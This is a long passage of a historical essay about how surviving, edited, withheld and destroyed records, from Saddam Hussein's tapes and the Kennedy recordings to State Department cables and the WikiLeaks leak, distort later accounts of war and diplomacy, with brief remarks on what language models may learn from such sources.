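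Fear was only part of the explanation. Amatzia Baram, another speaker at the event, said Saddam was confident that his army could fight the Americans to a standstill in Kuwait, and that they would leave early because they could not bear casualties. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) links the decision to the end of the Cold War. Saddam expected about five years of unchecked American power before Japan and Germany restored a balance, and he feared what the United States and Israel would do in the meantime. These explanations are in tension, but both could be true, since a leader can see an enemy as a long-term danger and still doubt its willingness to take casualties in a ground war.

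The same records also complicate the explanation of a case where deterrence succeeded. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons ready in January 1991 and did not use them against the American-led coalition. The usual explanation is that the American secretary of state, James Baker, had hinted at nuclear retaliation. Palkki concluded that deterrence did work, but for several reasons together, because Saddam already thought a nuclear attack was possible even if he held these weapons back.

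Recordings are incomplete too. They preserve what people dared to say in front of Saddam, and Baram reported that advisers survived by never giving him bad news. He also reported that Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion only four hours before it began. Letters sometimes show more. In September 1989 one half-brother warned Saddam that the United States was "the real danger", while another, the intelligence chief, found the letter too pessimistic. Wilson Center's *The Reopening of the Conflict Records Research Center Collections* describes both opinions. It also describes Saddam's talks with Soviet, Jordanian and Palestinian visitors, whom he was presumably trying to impress.

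Even so, the tapes can correct mistaken assumptions about Saddam's regime that Western archives cannot. According to *Locking Away Iraqi History* (2014), American policymakers at the time and many later writers made assumptions about the regime that its own records contradict. In *The Saddam Tapes*, Woods, Palkki and Stout similarly blame Western misreadings of the regime as much on unexamined assumptions as on missing facts.

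### How the Iraqi archive closed and reopened

The Conflict Records Research Center, a small Pentagon-funded archive in Washington, opened in 2010 and made about 143,000 pages and 200 hours of tape available to researchers. Brill estimates in *Reintroducing the Saddam Hussein Regime Collection of the Conflict Records Research Center* that American forces had captured between 100 and 200 million pages, so researchers could see at most one page in 700. They still produced 15 books and about 39 journal articles by mid-2015, when the centre, which cost just under $1 million a year, closed for lack of money. The United States had meanwhile sent most of the originals back to Iraq in 35,504 boxes, and Montgomery and Brill doubted that Iraqis would be able to study them until politics and security there improved.

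Pentagon lawyers then blocked a transfer to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Access resumed largely because the journalist Steve Coll sued for records he wanted for a book. War on the Rocks reported that he obtained material on nearly 100 hours of meetings and thousands of pages of documents. The Wilson Center's *The Latest Developments in the Odyssey of the Conflict Records Research Center* found no clear theme in what the Pentagon chose to release.

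Hoover opened its copy in October 2024. By then the disk that held the files had reportedly deteriorated, and some of the tapes Coll received appear to be missing from Hoover's set. Readers may not photograph or download anything, though after a first visit they can order up to ten English transcripts every three months. The Hoover Institution's catalogue entry, *Conflict Records Research Center records*, states that Hoover has not verified the translations.

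Coll gave his copies to the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, which had put a hundred records online by late 2024. A few months later, the Wilson Center (2025) told its members that it was ending its planned programmes to comply with an executive order. The online collection survived because the University of Maryland took it over (University of Maryland, *The Saddam Files*). Web crawlers can reach records on such a site, but not those in the reading room at Stanford. The Wilson Center's *Why Iraqi Scholars Still Need Access to the Archives* (2025) continues the criticism of these arrangements and asks what opportunities Iraqi researchers will have to work on their own country's past.

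### What matters more than winning

Surviving files, a patron, access to publishers and a widely read language explain these cases better than victory does. The German generals had all four. The Soviet Union won, but it kept its archives closed, and the official version its state-controlled media could impose at home found few readers in English. Haiti also won its war, but its historians had little access to the publishers whose books Europeans read. Saddam's government lost, but its files survived. People in another country decided which pages to translate and when to stop.

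The patron probably matters most, because it can supply the rest. The US Army gave the German officers documents, typists, translators and a distribution network. It also chose the topics. It wanted to know how to fight the Red Army, so it ordered studies of large-scale withdrawals and of partisans in forests.

The old saying is still partly true. The United States could act as patron in both cases because it had been on the winning side and held the files, so a victor decided which losers would be heard. We also can't infer from a few well-known examples how often losers succeed, because those who found no patron are missing from the examples, much as the aircraft that were shot down were missing from Wald's data.

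These conditions also affect training corpora. The US Army printed some of the German studies as official pamphlets, and US government publications are generally free of copyright. Most of the scholarship that corrects the studies is in copyrighted books. It is an open question whether this has affected any model's answers about the Eastern Front.

### The trouble with battle stories

Historians have also criticised the content of military history, whoever writes it. John Keegan opened *The Face of Battle* (1976) by admitting that he had never been in a battle, though he taught future officers at Sandhurst, the British military academy. He thought the traditional battle narrative had become a set of conventions in which whole regiments behave as one person and move as their commander wishes, and the dead and wounded disappear from the story as soon as they fall.

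Keegan reexamined Agincourt, Waterloo and the Somme to work out what could physically have happened. Writers describe cavalry crashing into infantry, but horses will generally not run into a solid line of men. At Waterloo, French cavalry mostly swerved around the British squares or stopped short of them. A charge worked if the infantry lost their nerve and ran. Someone who took the older stories literally would overrate shock and bold orders and underrate fear, exhaustion and confusion. Anyone who planned an operation on that basis would expect commanders to have much more control than they do.

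From the 1960s a broader movement, usually called "war and society" or the new military history, turned from campaigns to recruitment, taxation, industry, disease, civilians and the effects of war on ordinary life. Its complaint was partly that the older literature gave campaigns too much space relative to these subjects. If a library has fifty books on a general's manoeuvres and one on how his government paid for them, readers will tend to attribute victory to the manoeuvres. They may then advise a state to copy a winning plan without asking whether the state has the money, factories and public support that made the plan possible.

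Cathal Nolan's *The Allure of Battle* (2017) makes a related case about strategy. Leaders keep hoping for a quick, decisive battle, he argues, and in the modern period this has almost always led to long wars of exhaustion. "Almost everyone has been wrong that the war will be short," he says in a Boston University piece of the same title, because modern wars engage whole societies and their passions. Even the great battles of the major wars mainly wore down the enemy's strength faster, according to a summary of the book published by Royal Museums Greenwich.

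A review from West Point's Modern War Institute, *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle*, notes that Russell Weigley had partly anticipated the idea by describing Europe's "age of battles" as one of long, indecisive wars. Nolan adds an attack on the cult of the "great captain", the general whose genius decides wars. Saddam gave a late example of that cult in 1995, when his army was still weakened by defeat. He told his commanders that officers should learn from figures such as Erwin Rommel, a German general famous for his victories in a campaign that Germany lost.

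The wrong lesson to draw here is that a brilliant first strike will end a war before resources matter. But Nolan's own sample is selective. Mandel (2018), in *Book Review*, notes that the book concentrates on the biggest wars among major powers, with a tilt towards modern Europe. Such states can keep fighting after a defeat, so we would expect attrition to decide their wars. A reader who assumed that attrition decides every war would have been badly wrong about 1967, when Israel defeated three neighbours in six days.

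### Marshall's missing numbers

S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian, seemed to offer the data that battle narratives lacked. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he stated that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in combat, and often only 15%, ever fired their weapons. According to *American Heritage*, he was influential because he replaced anecdotes with hard numbers for something others had already sensed.

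Marshall seems to have had no data to support the numbers. He said he had interviewed about 400 companies soon after they fought. At some 125 men each, that would be around 50,000 soldiers. Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, searched Marshall's papers and concluded that his systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention", as the History News Network reports. John Westover, the aide who accompanied Marshall in Europe, didn't remember hearing him ask soldiers whether they had fired. According to HistoryNet, no surviving notebook records the question either.

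Marshall still had defenders. A former wartime assistant conceded in American Heritage's *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire* that Marshall tended to overdramatise himself, but thought him too easy a target. A letter in the magazine's *Marshall Continued* pointed out that he had made many other unwelcome observations about the army and asked why only this one should be disbelieved. Later researchers looked for other evidence, and the bibliography *‘SLAM (fraud)’ directory* lists "Right for the Wrong Reasons", a 2002 article on his Korean War figures.

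Some soldiers certainly did not fire, and the true share could have been large in certain units, but the precise figure is unreliable. A planner who trusted it would assume that four-fifths of an infantry force's firepower went unused, and that better training could multiply the force's strength without adding soldiers. Because many books repeated the figure, a reader could also mistake one man's assertion for agreement among many authorities.

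### The case for studying operations

Dennis Showalter, who later reviewed Smelser and Davies, had defended the older kind of history in a 1975 article called "A Modest Plea for Drums and Trumpets". Defenders like him accept that armies are social institutions but insist that they exist to fight, and that a history of war without the fighting leaves out its defining feature. Resources do not win wars by themselves, because somebody has to bring them to the right place, and two sides with similar means can lose men at very different rates. France and Britain were not hopelessly outmatched in men or tanks in May 1940, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks. That defeat would be hard to explain in an economic history, even though Germany went on to lose the war.

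Careful operational history has also corrected some of the worst errors in popular operational history. Megargee exposed the generals' overconfidence by studying how the German high command planned its campaign. Spiller was teaching at an army college when he examined Marshall's papers. The American researchers who interviewed Iraqi generals after 2003 modelled their project on the army's work with German officers, but they could compare the generals' accounts with recordings made at the time.

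## What do leaders' memoirs leave out?

Historians can also use recordings to check politicians' memoirs. They have done so most thoroughly for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, wrote the best-known account of the crisis. His brother, President John F. Kennedy, had secretly taped many of the meetings that his account describes.

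### The bargain over Turkey

The crisis began when American spy planes photographed nuclear missile bases that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. The president consulted a group of advisers called ExComm, then announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied in a private letter that he would withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly added a demand that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day a missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot.

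That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The National Security Archive, a Washington research organisation that collects declassified documents, has published Dobrynin's cable to Moscow alongside the participants' later accounts. Dobrynin reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey, but would need four or five months to remove the missiles there and could say nothing in public, because an open trade would split NATO. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing his missiles.

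The White House then hid the trade, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts. When Khrushchev sent a private letter to confirm the trade, Robert Kennedy returned it, explaining that such papers might surface one day and damage his career. The president's own recording system captured the phone calls in which he misled his three living predecessors about how the crisis had ended.

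He also helped two friendly journalists with an article in *The Saturday Evening Post* that December. The article made famous a remark by the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other side had blinked. It also quoted an unnamed official as saying that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, "wanted a Munich" because he favoured trading bases. According to the historian Gregg Herken, the president had pencilled in that line some weeks after making such a trade.

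A reader in December 1962 would have concluded that American firmness had ended the crisis, and that the only concession was a promise not to invade Cuba. Officials with access to secret papers were often no better informed. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) includes a Pentagon study from November 1962, whose writers did not know about the missile trade and credited the threat of "serious military action". Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak party leader that he had dropped his demand about the missiles in Turkey. Both alliances therefore held authentic secret papers that gave a wrong explanation of the outcome.

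### *Thirteen Days* and its editor

The first memoirs by the president's aides, including one by his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen in 1965, left out the trade. Robert Kennedy's book, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, the year after his assassination. In it, he recounts telling Dobrynin that there could be no quid pro quo, but that the president had long wanted the missiles out of Turkey and they would be gone soon after the crisis. This was the first public sign that Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had discussed those missiles. An attentive reader might have wondered about this, but the book still presented the outcome as a victory for firmness.

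Khrushchev contradicted this in a volume of memoirs published in 1974, saying that Kennedy had promised to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the withdrawal from Cuba. Readers could now find both lessons in print, each from a participant with a reputation to protect. In 1982 several of Kennedy's former advisers confirmed in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the president had given a private assurance about the missiles, but they denied that it was a "deal". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that their denials had usually been true "in the narrowest sense".

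In January 1989 former officials from both sides met in Moscow, and Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* understated the bargain. Sorensen then confessed that he had edited the book. He said Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit" that the missiles in Turkey were part of the deal, but that he had cut the passage because the deal was still secret. From then on, Americans had it on good authority that the president had combined firmness with a secret concession.

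Scholars still disagree about how much the concession mattered. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who also counted so few successes for deterrence, published Dobrynin's cable in English in 1994. They argue that the offer, together with Robert Kennedy's frankness about the danger, succeeded where threats alone might have failed. But the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded from Soviet sources that Khrushchev had already decided to accept the public terms when Dobrynin's report arrived. If they are right, the president may have offered more than he needed to. We know from the evidence that he offered the trade, but not whether threats would have worked without it.

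### What the tapes added

In the summer of 1962 President Kennedy had a Secret Service agent hide microphones in the Cabinet Room and the Oval Office, and most of his advisers did not know. The Harvard Crimson's *JFK Transcripts* (1983) reported the release of the first recordings from the Cuban missile crisis, which covered two meetings on 16 October. Historians gained access to the rest in the 1990s, and Philip Zelikow and Ernest May published a book of transcripts in 1997.

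Sheldon Stern, the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library, had heard the tapes in the early 1980s, while they were still secret. He had assumed that *Thirteen Days* was reliable, but the tape of the first meeting made him doubt it. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he checks nine of the book's claims against the recordings and rejects them all. Some are minor, such as Robert Kennedy's claim that Rusk often missed the meetings. Rusk attended 19 of the 20 that the president recorded. Kennedy also wrote that his brother had ordered the missiles out of Turkey some time before the crisis, but Stern finds that the president never gave such an order.

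Kennedy also presented himself as an early supporter of the blockade, but on the first day he argued for an invasion and looked for a pretext, wondering aloud whether they could "sink the Maine again or something". (The explosion of the American warship *Maine* in Havana harbour helped to start the war with Spain in 1898.) It was the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who raised the idea of a blockade that day, according to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007).

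Arthur Schlesinger's 1978 biography of Robert Kennedy portrays him as a dove from the start and quotes as evidence his warning on the first day that bombing Cuba would "kill an awful lot of people". Kennedy did say this, but the tape shows he was arguing that bombing was too weak a response and that the United States should invade. Schlesinger had found the words in Kennedy's private papers and could not have known their context.

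The most influential of the nine claims is about 27 October. Robert Kennedy wrote that he had suggested ignoring the demand about Turkey and answering only Khrushchev's earlier letter. Writers call this the "Trollope ploy", after an episode in Anthony Trollope's fiction in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern calls the story a myth that served to hide the real agreement. Nearly all the president's advisers opposed the trade, but he repeatedly predicted that Khrushchev would return to the Turkey demand and warned them that the trade would "look like a very fair trade" to any rational person.

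"Myth" is a little strong, because Stern also shows that Robert Kennedy pressed for a reply of this kind and that the president agreed to try it. But the president did not expect it to work, and he sent his brother to Dobrynin with the offer on Turkey that same evening. The transcripts add to the lesson of 1989 by showing that the president had wanted the compromise while most of his advisers urged firmness.

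Historians still disagree about Robert Kennedy's role. Matthew Hayes has defended it, and Stern published a sharp reply on History News Network. Kennedy sounded like a hawk in meetings, but he could still have been a careful messenger in private. The tapes refute his account of what he said to ExComm, but they can't show how much he contributed outside the room.

The recordings also have gaps, because Kennedy decided when to switch the machine on. Zelikow and May (2001), in *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, discuss suspicions that someone removed reels before the library received them. They think any tampering was limited to removing reels. They also find no sign that Kennedy taped only flattering moments, since early in the crisis he wondered on tape whether he had brought it on himself.

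### The ships and the submarine

A tape records what the people in a room believed, even when they were wrong. Robert Kennedy describes waiting on the morning of 24 October for news of two Soviet ships that ExComm believed were within a few miles of the blockade line. The journalist Michael Dobbs later plotted the ships' positions from American and Soviet records and found that they were more than 500 nautical miles away and heading home (National Security Archive, 2008). Khrushchev had ordered his missile ships to turn back on the morning of 23 October, soon after the president announced the discovery of the missiles on television.

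Kennedy's firmness seems to have worked, because Khrushchev ordered ships to turn back after Kennedy announced the blockade. But they did not turn back at the last moment. A leader who hoped to repeat Kennedy's success by holding out until enemy ships were in sight would be imitating a standoff that never happened.

Washington did not know about a far more dangerous encounter on 27 October. American forces had been dropping practice depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface. The State Department had told Moscow about these signals, but nobody told the crews. When the submarine B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed out and saw searchlights, low-flying aircraft and cannon fire. According to recollections collected by the National Security Archive (2022), he thought the war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the submarine's one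 nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December. The Russian press published the story in 1995, based on the memories of an officer named Vadim Orlov, and a conference in Havana made it widely known in 2002. The evidence is not strong. The men who described the call for the torpedo had not been on the conning tower with Savitsky. Arkhipov had been, but he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons when he spoke about that night. Still, a reader who believes even part of the story has to count luck, along with firmness and concession, among the reasons the crisis ended without nuclear war. Schlesinger had praised Kennedy's handling of the crisis as "matchlessly calibrated", but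 no one in Washington controlled the pressure on this submarine.

### Why memoirs mislead

Memoirists have reputations to protect, and some are running for office. About six months after President Kennedy's assassination, Kenneth O'Donnell, a former White House aide, read an early version of *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis. O'Donnell told him that he had thought John Kennedy was president during the crisis. Robert Kennedy reportedly replied, "He's not running, and I am."

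People can also misremember without meaning to deceive. Pierre Salinger, who had been the president's press secretary, came away from the Moscow conference disappointed. He wrote in his newspaper report, *Gaps in the Cuban Missile Crisis Story* (1989), that some veterans of the crisis judged 1962 by the calmer politics of 1989.

David Reynolds's *In Command of History* (2004) examines Winston Churchill's six-volume history of the Second World War. In that history, Churchill wrote that the question of whether Britain should fight on alone in 1940 never appeared on the War Cabinet's agenda. But the minutes, which became public in the early 1970s, record several discussions in late May about whether to explore peace terms through Italy. Churchill had argued against the idea, so disclosing the discussions would hardly have disgraced him. It would, however, have embarrassed Lord Halifax, the foreign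 secretary, who favoured the approach, and weakened the impression of national unity. Someone who had only Churchill's account would think that Britain's leaders never considered negotiating.

Churchill's history drew much of its authority from his access to official papers, but he printed many of his own memoranda and far fewer of the replies. Robert Kennedy had a similar advantage. Zelikow and May report that he used transcripts of the secret recordings when he drafted his book in 1967, and almost certainly listened to tapes. Few of the other participants knew the tapes existed. Quotations make a memoir look like documentary history, but rivals without the same access cannot check what the author left out.

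Transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls complicate the account in his memoirs. His staff made them while he served Presidents Nixon and Ford, he took them with him when he left office, and the US government began releasing them in bulk in 2004. In *Years of Upheaval* (1982), he denied that the United States had a part in the coup that overthrew Chile's president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973. Five days after the coup, he had told Nixon by telephone "we didn't do it", but then added "we helped them" and spoke of having created the conditions. Kissinger's denial, like Bundy's, could be true in the narrowest sense, but someone who had read only the memoir would think the Americans had been much less involved.

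Authors may also have to leave things out to keep them secret. Churchill could not reveal that Britain had read many of Germany's coded messages, a fact that stayed secret until the 1970s, so some decisions in his history seem more inspired than they were. Rusk kept quiet for over twenty-five years about a fallback plan from 27 October. If the private talks failed, the UN secretary-general would propose the missile trade as his own idea, and the president was prepared to accept it in public. Readers who didn't know about this plan could not tell how much the president was willing to concede.

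Opponents, dissenters and junior staff are mostly missing from the famous memoirs. Dobrynin remained ambassador until 1986 and could not publish his version. Stevenson had advised the president early in the crisis that nuclear bases anywhere were negotiable, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, but he died in 1965, long before the White House's story was discredited. Fidel Castro learned of the trade in the spring of 1963, when Khrushchev inadvertently read him a document that mentioned it, and concluded that Cuba had been a bargaining token. Readers learned about the submarine B-59 not from a leader's memoir but from Vadim Orlov, a relatively junior officer who had headed its radio intercept unit.

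Even the figure of thirteen days is Washington's count. Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) counts 59 days of crisis. The US Navy also had better information about the Soviet ships than *Thirteen Days* gives. Captain Isaac Kidd, a senior navy official, noted on 25 October 1962 that the ships had turned around two days earlier.

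### How one account becomes many

*Thirteen Days* has never been out of print. It was the basis for the 1974 television film *The Missiles of October*, and a Hollywood film in 2000 took its title and made the confrontation at sea its emotional centrepiece. The same confrontation appears in the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, a standard university text on the crisis, even though its co-author Zelikow had also edited the tapes. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson credits Robert Kennedy with turning ExComm towards diplomacy. Stern disputes this in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by History News Network.

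Stern experienced this himself. He spent fifteen minutes explaining to a television crew that the Trollope ploy was a myth. The finished programme showed him for five seconds, then cut to the actor Martin Sheen, who had once played the president, praising the ploy as brilliant.

Repetition of this kind can look like confirmation. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it did not. Reports from five independent witnesses would multiply the odds that it happened by 3⁵, or 243, but five books that all rely on the same witness should multiply them by only 3. A reader who doesn't know where the books got the story may treat them as independent and become far too confident.

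The idea that firmness won also influenced policy. According to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War documents, American policymakers drew analogies with the crisis in decisions from the gradual escalation in Vietnam to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Hardliners in Hanoi saw Soviet weakness in 1962 and decided to step up the war in the South. *Thirteen Days* came out after the early decisions on Vietnam, so it cannot have caused them. The press stories of 1962 and the silence of the few officials who knew better had already established the lesson. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, welcomed Stern's later book on these myths but doubted it would change many minds.

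### What only a memoir can preserve

Without memoirs, historians would know less about the trade. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) points out that the ten letters between the two leaders do not mention it. Robert Kennedy made sure that no exchange of letters would confirm it. Bundy's book is an important source for the meeting at which the president and his advisers agreed on what to tell Dobrynin. Khrushchev disclosed the promise fifteen years before Sorensen did, and Robert Kennedy's unedited diary apparently recorded it accurately. Even the published version conveys the mood in the White House on 24 October, when people there expected a clash at sea.

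Memories still need checking against each other. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington knew about the offer besides himself and the president. Sorensen remembered six people at the meeting that approved it, and Bundy counted nine.

Language models' training data also includes the corrections. Dobrynin's cable, Sorensen's confession and several of Stern's essays are free to read on the web, unlike most academic books on the crisis. A model could easily have learned about the trade, though it would still have to resolve the conflict between the accounts.

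No published study appears to have asked models how the Cuban missile crisis ended and checked whether they mention the missiles in Turkey. Researchers have used the crisis, or ones like it, to study other questions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, examines how models reason in simulated nuclear crises, not what they know about 1962.

*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents re-enact the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis to test a tool for designing social simulations. The agents reached a peaceful but tense settlement, as the real leaders did. But a supervising agent could inject events to bring them back whenever they strayed from the storyline, so the settlement is weak evidence of what the agents knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the script, which lists 29 factors that might influence the outcome. They include the missiles in Cuba, but none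 concerns the missiles in Turkey. One list proves very little, but a proper test should look for omissions of this sort.

The scores in that experiment are also hard to interpret. When Guo and colleagues made the simulated Kennedy a consistent hardliner, the crisis ended in limited fighting, yet one measure of the similarity between the agents' decisions and the real ones fell only from 53.5 to 50.9.

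*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) ran the Cuban missile crisis 60 times as a game of up to four moves, and 56 of the runs ended in de-escalation. It compared the moves with a historical sequence that includes an assurance about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. But it sorted every move into one of four broad types, so a retreat under threat and a retreat in return for the removal of those missiles would both count as de-escalation.

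A more direct test would be to ask a model why Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and then, in a separate conversation, ask it to advise a government in a similar crisis with the names changed. If the model described the trade in its first answer but never suggested a private concession in its second, missing information could not explain the omission.

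## What do secret and destroyed files remove from the record?

Historians could correct *Thirteen Days* because the tapes and Dobrynin's cable survived and governments eventually released them. Governments still withhold many other papers and have burned a great many more. Officials choose which papers to withhold or burn based on what they contain, so a policy can look quite different without them.

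### What stays secret longest

American presidents set most secrecy rules by executive order. Nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). Barack Obama's 2009 order called for releasing most secret records after 25 years. Agencies could keep a record secret longer if releasing it would, for example, identify an intelligence source, reveal a current war plan or seriously harm relations with another government. After 50 years, the main exceptions were records that would reveal human sources or the key designs of weapons of mass destruction.

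Other governments sometimes have a say in which files a country releases. Just before Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997, it agreed to consult Beijing before releasing its copies of the colony's files, according to Hurst's *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (2025).

Under these rules, some papers on a policy can be released while others stay secret. Harper writes that the State Department will often approve a document for release, but the CIA will insist on keeping it secret. Papers about diplomacy therefore tend to appear before papers about covert action, in which the sponsor tries to hide its role. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The State Department's official volume of documents on Iran in those years came out in 1989 and did not mention the CIA's role. Its readers would have read about long negotiations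 over oil, followed by the fall of the government, apparently without outside help. The department published a volume on the coup itself in 2017.

### Sixty-four secret attempts and six open ones

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched American archives for US attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. On the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs, she said she had expected to find perhaps 20 covert attempts, because students of foreign policy know about Iran, Guatemala, Chile and a few others. She found 64, each supported by at least three government documents. She counted only six open attempts in the same period, including the invasions of Grenada and Panama.

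By her definition, an attempt succeeded if the forces the United States backed came to power. The table combines figures from her interview with those her reviewers give in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-3* (2021). The covert total includes the last two rows.

| Attempts | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Covert | 64 | 25 | 39% |
| Open and covert together | 70 | 29 | 41% |
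| Covert support in elections | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Covert support for armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |

The full list of US attempts to change a foreign government is more than ten times as long as the list of open attempts, and most of the attempts on it failed. Someone with only the open list would conclude that the United States rarely tried and usually succeeded. O'Rourke argues in her summary of *Covert Regime Change* that earlier researchers, who looked only at open operations, missed most of the cases and misunderstood why states attempt regime change.

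The comparison does not prove that secrecy made operations fail. It includes only six open cases, and the US government chose different methods for different targets. Covert attempts succeeded about 70% of the time against American allies but only about 10% of the time against Soviet allies. O'Rourke adds that in many of the elections the American-backed party was already ahead in the polls, so it might have won without help.

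Publicity also distorts the list of covert cases. Iran, Guatemala and Chile all ended with the government's fall, which makes covert action look more effective than it was, although the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba is just as famous. Secret election funding can make covert action look less effective, because a party that had won with American money had no reason to say so, and some of these successes stayed secret for decades. Without the 16 election cases, the covert success rate drops from 39% to 27%.

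O'Rourke doubts that she found every case. Her rule of three documents keeps out rumours, but it also excludes any operation whose papers are closed or gone. In the early 1960s, the CIA destroyed many of its files on the Iranian coup.

Access to the secret files didn't guarantee better decisions. According to O'Rourke, several studies commissioned by the CIA or the president during the Cold War all found that covert action seldom worked and was not worth the trouble it caused. John F. Kennedy received such a warning shortly before the Bay of Pigs. An adviser with the full record could have told him how seldom covert action worked, but might not have changed his mind.

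### Gaps in the State Department's cables

O'Rourke had to find her cases one at a time. The historian Matthew Connelly and three co-authors looked for patterns across a whole archive instead, in Souza, Coelho and colleagues' *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016). They used more than 900,000 State Department cables from the 1970s, which the government had since released together with their original markings, from "unclassified" to "secret". (Neither this collection nor the later WikiLeaks one contains "top secret" documents.)

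The researchers trained a set of algorithms on two-thirds of the cables and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this until every cable had been tested. The algorithms used each cable's text, subject line, keywords, sender, recipient and responsible office. The algorithms identified 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. No algorithm could have done this if officials had applied the markings at random. The share of secret cables was highest for arms control talks, messages to and from military headquarters, and the embassies in Cairo and Tel Aviv. About 15% of cables concerning Middle Eastern countries were secret, compared with about 2% for Latin America.

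A cable marked secret in 1975 may be public today, so Souza and colleagues also examined the cables that researchers still cannot read. The government had withheld the text of 410,539 cables and released only basic details such as the date and sender. These cables were no more likely to have been marked secret than the ones it released (5.2% against 5.3%). Officials had withheld many of them to protect personal information. This is good evidence that formal withholding does not always remove the most important papers.

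Archivists had meant to keep another 128,026 cables whose text no longer existed in the department's database. Secret cables were more likely to have lost their text (22%) than those with the two lowest markings (6.5%). In one category reserved for communications of the most senior officials, only 38% of cables still had their text.

Most of these losses date from 1975 and 1976, and several fall within particular weeks. If they were spread evenly over the decade, they would hardly matter, because secret cables would be under-represented by only about a sixth (78% survive, compared with 93.5% of low-level cables). Almost nothing remains in the database from the first half of December 1975, when President Gerald Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, met Indonesia's President Suharto in Jakarta. A paper copy of the cable about that meeting survived, and the government released it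 in full in 2001. It showed that Ford had approved Suharto's plan to conquer East Timor. Other gaps coincide with the military coup in Argentina, Syria's intervention in Lebanon and the Soweto uprising in South Africa.

Later in December 1975, Kissinger complained about a cable that seemed to confirm that the United States had broken its own law over East Timor. "Everything on paper will be used against me," he said. That cable is also missing from the database. The gaps in the database stop when he left office.

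The evidence doesn't show that Kissinger had the files deleted. The National Archives says that the State Department lost some texts while moving them between computer systems and deliberately deleted others. Souza and colleagues point out that Kissinger's staff were dealing with many other subjects in the same weeks, and that nobody's motive can be inferred from the data. Many of the missing cables survive on microfilm, where a historian with enough time can read them, but a corpus built from the electronic files will lack them.

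### Estimating the size of a leak

The microfilm exists because the department kept a second copy. Outsiders usually don't know how many documents they are missing. The US government's last published count of its classification decisions covers 2017. That year, officials made 58,501 new decisions to classify information and 49 million decisions to classify documents that reused information already classified. Harper reports that the agencies' figures were so poor that the office responsible then stopped counting.

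Gill and Spirling (2015), in *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, found a way around this for one collection. WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing more than 250,000 American diplomatic cables in November 2010. The cables carried serial numbers. Allied statisticians had used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many tanks Germany was building, and Gill and Spirling adapted the method. If every number is equally likely to leak, the standard estimate of the total is

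m + m/k − 1

where k is the number of leaked cables and m is the highest number among them. The leaked numbers lie about m/k apart on average, so the true total is probably about one such step beyond the highest. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 60 cables leaked from one embassy in one year, and that the highest was number 1,180. The embassy probably sent about 1,199, of which 5% leaked.

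Three versions of this calculation gave very similar results, and Gill and Spirling added another that accounted for the cables' dates. They concluded that about 5% of all cables from the period had leaked, which implies a total of around five million cables. The share that leaked varied widely between embassies and years.

Souza and colleagues doubt that the leak was a random sample, because it seems to mention the Wrangel Islands, in the Arctic, more often than Russia. The estimate of the total could still hold if the sample was somewhat skewed, since it depends on the cables' serial numbers and not on their subjects. But someone who used the leaked cables as a guide to American diplomacy would need them to be typical, and they probably aren't. Like Wald's count of departing aircraft, Gill and Spirling's method shows how many cases are missing but not what was in them.

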